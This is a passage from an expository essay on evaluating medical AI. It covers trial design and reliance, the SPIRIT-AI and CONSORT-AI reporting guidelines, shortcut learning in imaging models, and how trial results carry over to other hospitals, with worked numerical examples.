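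Their last suggestion is to have the software assist with every patient but randomly vary how much help it gives. All the endoscopists would expect alerts, and nobody would deliberately mislead them. This looks like the best of the three designs, because it would also show how the benefit changes with the amount of help, as a dose-response study does for a drug. However, endoscopists who trust the software may search less carefully when it gives no alert. They might then find fewer polyps with a few alerts than with no software, and the comparison would again exaggerate the benefit. Adding an arm with the software openly switched off would reveal this.

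### Novelty and reliance

Clinicians need time to learn what a new system can do, how severely it grades disease and how to interpret its probabilities. Until then they may distrust it, or concentrate harder because it is new. Genin and Grote point out that this period takes up most of a short trial. In routine use, clinicians may later ignore the system or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and checking how the difference between the arms changes over time.

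The benefit of a model depends on whether clinicians can tell its good advice from its bad advice. Suppose a physician and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 and the physician about the other 40. She makes 60 correct diagnoses if she always defers to the model and 40 if she never does. If she accepts 80% of its correct advice and rejects 70% of its wrong advice, she makes 76. A trial could therefore find a large benefit, a small one or harm, depending on how physicians respond to the same outputs.

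Recent trials of language models found that clinical officers in Kenya seldom followed good advice in full, and that health workers in Nigeria ordered some unnecessary tests because of bad advice. The null result for patients in Kenya therefore reflects how the model was used as well as the model itself. With more training for the officers, or a display that was harder to ignore, the same model might have done better.

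Explanations might help clinicians decide when to trust a model. Tschandl and colleagues argue that saliency maps can also teach novices where to look. Genin and Grote add that this works only if the model's judgements and its apparent reasons are reliable. When they wrote in 2021, no trial had examined whether explanations make medical AI more useful as decision support. The later CONCERN trial did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score.

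To find out, investigators could randomise patients to usual care, software alone or software with explanations, and calculate

benefit of explanations = E[Y(software with explanations)] − E[Y(software alone)]

The difference between software with and without explanations is probably smaller than the difference between software and usual care, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Investigators may therefore need to start with experiments on stored cases, in which many clinicians can assess the same images with and without explanations.

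### Patients whose images the software rejects

Google Health installed software that detects diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The software accepted only high-quality images, to ensure accuracy. Many clinics took their photographs in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff asked the affected patients to come back another day. Poor internet connections also made images hard to upload.

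The Thai project was not a randomised trial, but Genin and Grote use it to show how rejected images could bias one. The AI arm would lose patients from poorly equipped clinics, who are probably poorer than average, while the control arm would keep them. Suppose the software has no effect on health and rejects the images of one patient in five. Of these patients, 20% later lose some of their sight, compared with 10% of the others. The rate of sight loss would be 12% in the control arm and, after the exclusions, 10% in the AI arm, so the software would appear to prevent a sixth of the cases.

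Investigators can avoid this error with an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the arm they were randomised to, even if the software could not read their images. Genin and Grote recommend reporting it, where possible, alongside a per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients who received the planned care. Investigators can also check image quality before randomisation, so that both arms lose the same kinds of patients. The result then applies only to patients whose images pass the check, and a clinic with poor lighting may have few of them.

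### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Readers can judge these problems only if investigators describe the package in enough detail. Two guidelines from 2020 list the details to include. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, which investigators write before a trial begins, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of the results. Each adds items about AI to a general checklist for randomised trials.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers chose the guidelines' items. In May 2019 they searched a large trial registry and found 316 AI trials, only seven of which had published results. They used these trials, earlier research and expert advice to draw up 29 candidate items. In an online survey, 103 people, including clinicians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, rated the importance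 of each item. A group of 31 then met for two days in January 2020 to discuss and vote on the items, each of which needed 80% of the votes to pass.

The meeting approved 14 items for CONSORT-AI and 15 for SPIRIT-AI, the guideline set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. The item on poor-quality or missing input data, which would have covered the rejected images in Thailand, fell short of 80% in both votes. It passed with 97% after the group reworded it.

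The main items in CONSORT-AI follow the package fairly closely:

- **Version:** Investigators state which version of the software they used, whether earlier studies tested the same one and whether it changed during the trial.
- **Input:** They explain how they obtained and selected the data, what quality the software required and what happened to patients whose data fell short. They report exclusions before randomisation separately from those after it.
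- **Human-AI interaction:** They describe what users had to do with the input, what expertise and training they needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. For software that gives the probability of skin cancer, this includes the probability at which doctors would remove the lesion.
- **Errors:** They report any analysis of the software's errors, or explain why they did not do one.
- **Access:** They state whether and how other people can obtain the software or its code.

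The SPIRIT-AI items are similar, but under them investigators also describe the existing evidence for the software and say whether it comes from a similar use, setting and population.

### How completely trials report the package

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The median trial complied with 90% of all items, including those from the general checklist, and with 86% of the AI items. The table shows how compliance varied between items. Trials to which an item did not apply count as compliant.

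| AI item | Trials that complied |
|---|---|
| Version of the software | 20% |
| Access to the software or code | 42% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing data | 63% |
| Criteria for including input data | 74% |
| Analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one | 77% |
| Users' role in handling the input, and their expertise | 97% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% |

Despite the high medians, four out of five trials did not state the version, so a hospital could not tell from the report whether the product on sale was the one in the trial. This can matter because the two versions of Transpara differed noticeably in how many cancers they gave the top score. Some of the percentages also make trials look more open than they were, because a report complies with the item on errors if it justifies having no analysis, and with the item on access if it says that nobody else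 can obtain the code.

Only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Their median compliance with all items was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 reports that mentioned no guideline. The guideline may have helped, but careful investigators are also more likely to use one. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Some reports also omitted general items. Just under a third of the trials gave access to the full protocol, and 18 did not report whether anyone was blinded.

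The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced the general 2010 checklist on which CONSORT-AI is based, and the *SPIRIT 2025 statement* has revised the one for protocols. Under the new CONSORT checklist, investigators should now report, where relevant, the eligibility criteria for the people who deliver an intervention, who delivered it and whether they did so as planned. Readers of an AI trial could then learn how experienced the clinicians were and how often they used the software as intended.

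The current version of CONSORT-AI dates from 2020. Hopewell and colleagues advise investigators to keep using the existing extensions until their developers align them with the new checklist. Moher, Boutron and colleagues, in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, plan to contact those developers and reduce the number of extensions. In August 2026, the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed no revision of CONSORT-AI, although an unlisted one could be under way.

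### What complete reporting leaves open

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are reporting guidelines and do not prescribe a trial's methods. Investigators could comply with every item by accurately describing a two-week trial with four clinicians and a misleading sham. Compliance therefore does not make a trial reliable, but it helps readers see why they should doubt a weak one.

Neither guideline has an item about which input features the model relies on. Investigators specify the type of model, its input and its output. If the output includes a saliency map, they describe the map as part of the output, but they do not have to show that it reflects what the model used.

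The developers of the guidelines included the item on error analysis in response to the opacity of AI systems. Liu and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect or explain a system's errors, and that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the diagnosis. The developers encourage investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients, which can provide a first clue about the features a model relies on. If most of the missed cancers in a trial came from one make of scanner, for example, investigators would have a reason to test whether the model was responding to the scanner.

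## Laboratory tests for shortcuts, and whether trials can find them

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that is correlated with a disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease, as when a mammography model responds to the make of scanner. Training does not prevent this, because a network can use anything in the image that reduces the loss, and a shortcut is often easier to learn than the disease. A metal letter in the corner of a chest X-ray, for example, is easier to learn than pneumonia because it varies less between patients.

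Developers usually test a model on images they held back from training, but this rarely exposes a shortcut. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both the training and test images. Ratti and Zuchowski write that people usually notice a shortcut only once the model starts making mistakes. Researchers have several ways to look for one earlier.

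### Testing at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a healthcare network in Indiana (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A neural network trained on X-rays from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

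Even at the two original hospitals, the network was worse at recognising pneumonia than its combined AUC of 0.931 suggests. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. It did better on the combined group because about three-quarters of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without came from different hospitals, and the hospital alone was usually enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

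Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue by changing each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training data. When both rates were 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the cue by setting the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

An outside test can still miss a shortcut if it includes few patients with the disease. The Indiana test set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The AUC of a network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.756 at Indiana, but the difference could be due to chance.

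### Matching patients on the suspected cue

Another method is to compare patients who share the cue. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets that paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one showing no fracture from a similar patient.

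| Variables on which they matched patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these plus hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the order was a priority | 0.52 |

A model that could detect fractures would still have distinguished the matched patients with fractures from those without, but this one performed close to chance. It probably had little opportunity to learn what a fracture looks like, because the team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers. Another hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues trained on detailed close-ups of the joint, kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, although its patients were matched on fewer variables.

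Matching only on age and sex would have missed the Mount Sinai model's shortcut. The method works only if someone has recorded the cue and thought to include it.

### Comparing subgroups

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found a shortcut through a radiologist's review of the errors made by a well-known type of chest X-ray model. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, whereas 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

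The radiologist had to recognise the pattern, but he did not have to suspect drains in advance. The team also tried a simple program that grouped the images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of the collapsed lungs in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many errors. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the program failed to separate the subgroups that mattered.

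Later work tries to find subgroups that nobody has labelled. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing recorded categories cannot reveal failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal. Clustering may miss them too, because training tends to make networks discard that kind of variation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another method, CAPRA, for hospitals whose records are too incomplete to define the groups.

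### Editing the cue in or out

A drop in accuracy at another hospital can have many causes. Changing only the cue in an image is a more direct test of whether the model uses it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested models of a kind that many teams had published early in the pandemic for shortcuts. The Covid-19 X-rays in the training data came from scientific papers and websites, and the others came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The team then swapped the letters that mark a patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative image. The predictions shifted with the letters, and by more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

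They also warn that a model can pass a test on outside data because the shortcut works there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either could be associated with Covid-19 at many hospitals.

Researchers can do something similar with models that read health records. Grote describes a team that took a model for predicting kidney injury, set the weights of individual variables to zero, and observed how its predictions changed. Images are harder to edit, particularly because networks can use cues people cannot see, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports.

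Image generators have made larger edits possible. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding at a time, such as a lung mass, to X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. Adding one finding changed the scores for the others in all four existing models they tested. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often added an unrequested enlarged heart. When the team trained a new model on real and edited images, its AUC at outside hospitals improved for five of six findings. But the new model tended to score one finding too low when another was present, because each edited image had shown only one.

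### Removing a known shortcut

Kina and Petersen (2026) also studied chest drains in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others, so the odds of a collapsed lung were nine times as high when a drain was present. A standard network's scores reflected this difference. On a small test set where only patients without a collapsed lung had drains, its AUC was 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

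Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if a collapsed lung were equally common in both groups. The AUC on the reversed test set rose to 0.73, so the network must have learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut. On images that followed the original pattern, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The method also requires someone who knows about the cue and can tell which images contain it.

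Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of removing a known cue during training. The best models were trained more often on rare combinations of cue and disease, and were also trained to represent the two separately.

Adding training data can make a model perform worse. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on screening mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador, where it reached an AUC of 0.737. When they added abnormal mammograms from two outside collections, the AUC on the same Canadian test set fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. They had processed all the images identically, but a network could still identify their source almost perfectly. Because every added image was abnormal, looking like an outside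 image always indicated disease during training, but this cue didn't help distinguish Canadian women with disease from those without it.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that picks out images for people to check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a popular Covid-19 collection. It found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated, though these may contain other shortcuts.

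### A cue that tells clinicians nothing new

Suppose a doctor using the Mount Sinai hip-fracture model examines a patient and puts the chance of a fracture at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She has ordered a priority X-ray because the patient fell. The model detects the same facts from the image and returns a score that would normally multiply the odds by four. If she treats the score as new evidence, she raises her estimate to even odds, or 50%, although the chance is still 20%.

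A trial would probably show that this model detects no more fractures than usual care, and perhaps leads to more unnecessary scans. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who makes this mistake by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for patient data alone and 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap. In their simulation, the overlap reduced the score's benefit but did not eliminate it.

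Whether a trial would expose such a cue depends on the endpoint. A model that detects chest drains would do well if investigators counted how many collapsed lungs it flagged, but badly if they measured how soon patients received treatment, because the patients it flagged would already have been treated. Even then, the investigators would see only a lack of benefit, which could also mean that doctors had ignored the alerts.

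A non-inferiority trial is an even weaker test. If one radiologist finds almost as many cancers as two, a programme could use a nearly useless score to decide which examinations get a second reader, and the result might still be non-inferior. This does not seem to have happened in MASAI, because the small share of examinations with the top score contained most of the AI arm's cancers in the safety analysis.

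### A cue that holds at every trial site

A trial can also show a real benefit that depends on a shortcut. A hypothetical trial at Mount Sinai and the NIH could test the model trained on X-rays with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at the two sites. If the model moved suspicious X-rays to the front of a shared queue, patients with pneumonia might well be treated sooner, because most of them would be at Mount Sinai. The model would be much less useful in Indiana, where all the patients attend the same hospital network and it couldn't use the hospital as a cue.

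Adding sites makes a trial more likely to expose a shortcut, provided the sites differ. Suppose a cue works at 80% of hospitals. The chance that it works at every site is 41% (0.8⁴) for four hospitals chosen at random, but about 0.1% for 30. Trial sites are seldom a random sample. MASAI's four sites had the same make of mammography machine and the same team of radiologists, so for some cues they were effectively one site. If a cue fails at only a few hospitals, the failure will also not show in the average result unless investigators compare the sites. Applying a result to a hospital outside the trial is a separate problem.

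### A cue that harms a small group

The hardest shortcut to detect is one that helps most patients and harms a few. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and 50 of them belong to a minority group, such as women with breast implants or women whose clinics use an unusual scanner. Without the software, screening finds 74% of cancers in both groups. The software raises this to 82% in the majority but lowers it to 40% in the minority, because its scores are too low for these women and radiologists look less carefully at their scans.

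| Cancers found | Majority (950) | Minority (50) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 703 (74%) | 37 (74%) | 740 (74%) |
| With software | 779 (82%) | 20 (40%) | 799 (79.9%) |

Overall sensitivity rises by almost six percentage points, because 76 more cancers are detected in the majority and only 17 fewer in the minority. Interval cancers would probably fall as well, so the trial would be a success by either measure.

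A trial with 400 cancers per arm, about as many as MASAI had, would include around 20 per arm in the minority group. On average, screening would find about 15 of the 20 without the software and 8 with it. The software almost halves sensitivity in this group, but an exact test on those counts gives p = 0.054. The trial would miss the harm roughly half the time, even if the investigators had planned to examine this group. If they examined ten groups and corrected for the number of tests, they would miss it more often.

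Smaller harms are practically impossible for a trial to detect. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 74% to 60%, a trial would need about 176 minority cancers in each arm. This means around 3,500 cancers altogether, or more than 400,000 women per arm at the rates in MASAI.

### Is a useful cue a fault?

A model can be right to use information other than signs of the disease. Doctors consider age when they assess a lump, although age is not a sign of cancer in the image. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a feature can support a prediction without causing the outcome, and that even an association due to a common cause can be useful in a particular setting. If a mammography model inferred a woman's age from her breast tissue and raised her score accordingly, a screening programme could reasonably use that score to decide who gets a second reader.

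Badgeley and colleagues go further for models that make decisions without a clinician. They think such a model can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows it uses them. They see a problem when a clinician combines the model's score with facts the score already reflects. But they underestimate the risk of the autonomous model. If it relies on which orders doctors mark as a priority, a change in the hospital's ordering rules could suddenly make it worse, and the staff would have no reason to connect the two.

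Even a cue that holds across hospitals can be a bad one for a model to use. Chest drains indicate a collapsed lung at almost any hospital, but it doesn't help to find a collapsed lung that doctors have already treated. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death under usual care, but using that pattern to send them home would have been dangerous. Whether a model should use a cue therefore depends on what people do with its score. A trial of the model in its intended use tests this better than a laboratory can, unless the harm falls on a group too small for the trial to detect it.

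### What to add to a trial

Investigators can plan to compare results across scanners, sites, breast densities and any other groups in which they suspect a problem. The comparison takes little extra work but is often inconclusive. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports lower sensitivity on one type of scanner, but suggests this may be because few of the images came from it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustMRI had too few cancers to compare by type. Subgroup results should therefore come with confidence intervals, and nobody should read "no significant difference" in a group of 20 as evidence of safety.

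Reviewing errors makes better use of small numbers. In the invented trial, the AI arm would miss about 80 of its 400 cancers, and 12 of those misses (15%) would be in the minority group, which has only 5% of the cancers. A radiologist who reviewed all 80 might notice this if the women had something visible in common, such as an implant, even if nobody had recorded it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that reviewers can easily overlook rare subgroups, so failing to find a problem this way is weak evidence that there isn't one.

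Stored images can make up for the small number of such cases in a trial. Investigators could collect mammograms from 200 women in the minority group with known cancers, far more than the trial would include, and estimate the share that receive a high score to within about 7 percentage points. They could also match these women with others on the suspected cue, or edit the cue out of the images and see whether the scores recover. These tests put no patients at risk and don't require access to the model's weights, though the developer has to allow them.

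Scores on stored images do not show how radiologists would use those scores. Low scores might do little harm if radiologists would have spotted the cancers anyway. Investigators could find out by showing radiologists the same images with and without the scores, or by recruiting extra women from the affected group into the trial. They can recruit these extra women only if they test the stored images before the trial begins.

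## Carrying trial results to other hospitals, scanners and populations

Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, argues that a trial alone cannot show what a treatment would do for patients elsewhere. A well-run trial supports an "it-works-somewhere" claim, that the treatment caused the outcome in some of the participants. A screening programme outside Sweden that wants to apply the MASAI results needs an "it-will-work-for-us" claim about the software and its own patients. Randomisation does not justify inferring the second claim from the first unless the participants were a representative sample of the programme's patients, which is rare.

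External validity is the extent to which a trial's result holds in other settings. The usual advice is to apply a result only in settings like those of the trial. Cartwright objects that investigators run trials because they don't know all the factors that affect the outcome, so they will also have trouble judging which similarities matter.

### Supporting factors

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) explain why effects differ between places. A television left on overnight can burn down a house, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring and material that catches fire easily. They call these other conditions support factors. If T is 1 for a patient who receives the treatment and 0 for one who does not, patient i's outcome is

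Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ)Tᵢ + (the effects of other causes)

where wᵢ lists the patient's support factors and θ(wᵢ) is the effect that the treatment has when those factors are present. A trial estimates the average of θ(wᵢ) among its participants. Another population will have the same average effect only if its support factors produce the same average, and these are often the things that vary from place to place. For mammography software they might include a second radiologist to look at high-scoring images and enough biopsy appointments for the women who are recalled.

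*Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) reduces the requirement to two conditions. The treatment must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and some people in the new place must have a complete set of the support factors. The Heimlich manoeuvre meets both conditions almost everywhere, because nearly everyone's airway has the same structure. Cartwright adds that we can rely on it so widely because we understand why it works, and that a handful of trials could not have justified the same confidence.

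This may be too demanding as a general rule. Deaton and Cartwright accept that it is sometimes plausible for a drug or procedure to work the same way everywhere, but they object to treating this as the default.

### The transport formula

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a trial's result can be adjusted to fit another population. In the simplest case, the formula is

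P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, such as finding an adenoma, and x is the kind of care, with or without software. do(x) means that someone assigns x, as in a trial, rather than observing who receives it. z is a characteristic on which the two settings differ. P stands for probabilities in the trial, P* for probabilities in the new setting, and Σ_z for a sum over the values of z. A hospital can therefore apply the trial's results without running its own trial, by counting the share of its patients with each value of z and weighting the trial's result for each group by that share.

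Suppose, using invented figures, that polyp-detection software helps endoscopists who find few adenomas much more than those who find many.

| Endoscopists | Detection without software | With software | Share of colonoscopies in the trial | Share at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low detectors | 30% | 42% | 50% | 10% |
| High detectors | 50% | 52% | 50% | 90% |

In the trial, the software raises the detection rate from 40% to 47%, a gain of 7 percentage points. At the hospital, the formula gives 0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 52% = 51% with the software and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50% = 48% without it. The expected gain there is 3 points, less than half the trial's, even though the software and the endoscopists' responses to it are the same.

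The adjustment makes the hospital's estimate less precise, because the estimate then depends mostly on half of the trial's patients. The adjusted estimate is about as precise as an unadjusted one from a trial with 40% fewer patients.

The formula is valid only if z includes everything that changes the software's effect and differs between the two settings. It must also exclude anything the software changes. For example, endoscopists withdraw the colonoscope more slowly when they use the software, so a hospital could not simply weight the results by its current withdrawal times. It would also need to know how the software would alter them.

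### What belongs in z

Pearl and Bareinboim show that data alone cannot settle which differences between populations to adjust for. In their example, investigators run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results in New York, where people have different language skills. Language skill does not affect the outcome, but it is related to age, which does affect the outcome and was not recorded. If New Yorkers are older, the investigators may need to reweight the results. If they are the same age but learn languages earlier, reweighting would introduce an error. Both explanations fit the same data, so the investigators have to know how the difference came about.

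The endoscopists' detection rates could cause the same problem, because a rate depends on the patients as well as on the endoscopist's skill. Suppose the trial enrolled people with positive stool tests, who have many adenomas, and the hospital mostly examines healthier people. The hospital's skilled endoscopists might find adenomas in only 35% of patients. An analyst who used the trial's cut-off would then count these endoscopists as low detectors and predict a gain of nearly 12 points instead of 3.

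Results from ordinary practice are hard to interpret. In the EndoMind trial in private practices, the gain was only 1.6 points, compared with 8 in the 2024 meta-analysis. The doctors were experienced and may have needed less help, but their patients also differed from those in many earlier trials. The smaller gain could also be due to chance, since the trial was small enough that its result is compatible with a true gain of almost 8 points.

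People can think of experience and patient mix without knowing anything about the network, but opacity matters when the missing factor is in the image. Suppose the hospital in the invented example uses another maker's video system, on which the software is only half as helpful. The true gain is then 1.5 points, but the formula still gives 3, and the confidence interval does not reflect the mistake. If developers knew that the network relied on a colour or texture that varies between video systems, they would know to include the system in z. Without that knowledge, the hospital has a long list of differences and no good way to choose which to include.

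Even the right choice of z may not be enough. If every site in a trial used the same make of equipment, as in MASAI, the trial has no results for other makes to reweight. Deaton and Cartwright also repeat Muller's objection that such methods require the detailed causal knowledge that randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is correct, but it applies to any attempt to use a trial's results elsewhere. A hospital that adopts the average result unchanged also assumes that nothing important belongs in z.

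### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand and India

The Thai clinics where Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs lacked several support factors. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images.

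Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found problems such as bad lighting and slow internet connections by watching and interviewing nurses at the 11 clinics. They did not need to know how the network recognised eye disease. An explanation of its diagnoses would not have revealed these problems, so in this case evidence about the care pathway was more useful than evidence about the network's computation.

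The software's accuracy held up well in later studies. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. Specificity was almost the same. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled 4,537 patients from 45 Indian sites that used cameras from three manufacturers. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

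The Indian figures somewhat overstate the software's performance, because they cover only images that the software accepted and on which three human graders could agree. The software classed 20.9% of the images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the graders. It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the graders could read. Clinics referred all patients with unreadable images, so these patients could still get care if they were able to reach an eye specialist.

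The transport formula, with z as age, can predict how often the software will reject images at another clinic. In India, the software rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, who were about a third of the patients, and 14.9% from younger ones. A clinic where four-fifths of patients are over 60 should expect the software to reject 0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 14.9%, or 29%, of its images. That is a better forecast than the overall Indian rate of 20.9%, but it assumes that the clinic's lighting, cameras and staff are like those in India. The Thai experience is a reason to measure the rejection rate on site before estimating the number of referrals.

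Accuracy does not always carry over. Genin and Grote describe a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts that seemed to outperform doctors on stored cases. In a later randomised trial, it was less accurate than senior consultants.

### A sepsis model at four health systems

In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models performed worse, and more variably, in outside tests than in the company's own.

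The first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, and used the same weights at every hospital. Epic kept it proprietary, but it was about as simple as a clinical model can be. A simple structure is evidently not enough to make a model work everywhere.

Knowing the model's inputs did help to explain its failures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have been one cause. A doctor who has prescribed antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the warning may come too late to help. The predictor's usefulness also depends on how quickly a hospital's doctors prescribe antibiotics. Someone who knew that the model used this predictor could have included prescribing habits in z.

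Epic's second version, from 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to read, but each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The new version had a higher AUC at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the table shows the new version's.

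| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early to score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The scores in the second row matter most to a hospital that wants to copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The last row also matters. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. An alert that catches 60% of the cases left after this exclusion catches only about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

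The differences in AUC are harder to interpret. The median visit lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, but nearly a day in Michigan. Many short visits are for minor problems, and those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The model could therefore have a lower AUC in Michigan even if it was just as good at assessing any particular patient.

The improvement over the first version suggests that local tuning can make up for a less readable model. But Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its methods at the same time, so the study cannot show how much the tuning contributed. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the alerts saved lives.

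### Varied sites and local tests

A hospital that doesn't know what belongs in z could look for trials at many different sites. If the software helps almost everywhere, the unknown factors cannot matter much. Cartwright accepts this argument when the sites are numerous and varied and there is some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate the need for such a reason with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, and then one morning he wrings its neck. Seeing more mornings would not have helped the chicken, because the earlier ones were all alike in the respect that mattered.

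A varied set of trials usually gives better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how conditional cash payments to families affect school attendance. All but four were positive, and the full set ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The six recent colonoscopy trials show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with gains of between half a percentage point and 8 points.

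Suppose the true gain from some software averages 7 points across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4. After enough trials, investigators would know the average almost exactly, but the gain at the next hospital could still be anywhere from about −1 to 15 points, and the software would do harm at roughly one hospital in 25. To narrow that range, investigators have to find out why the hospitals differ, which again means studying z.

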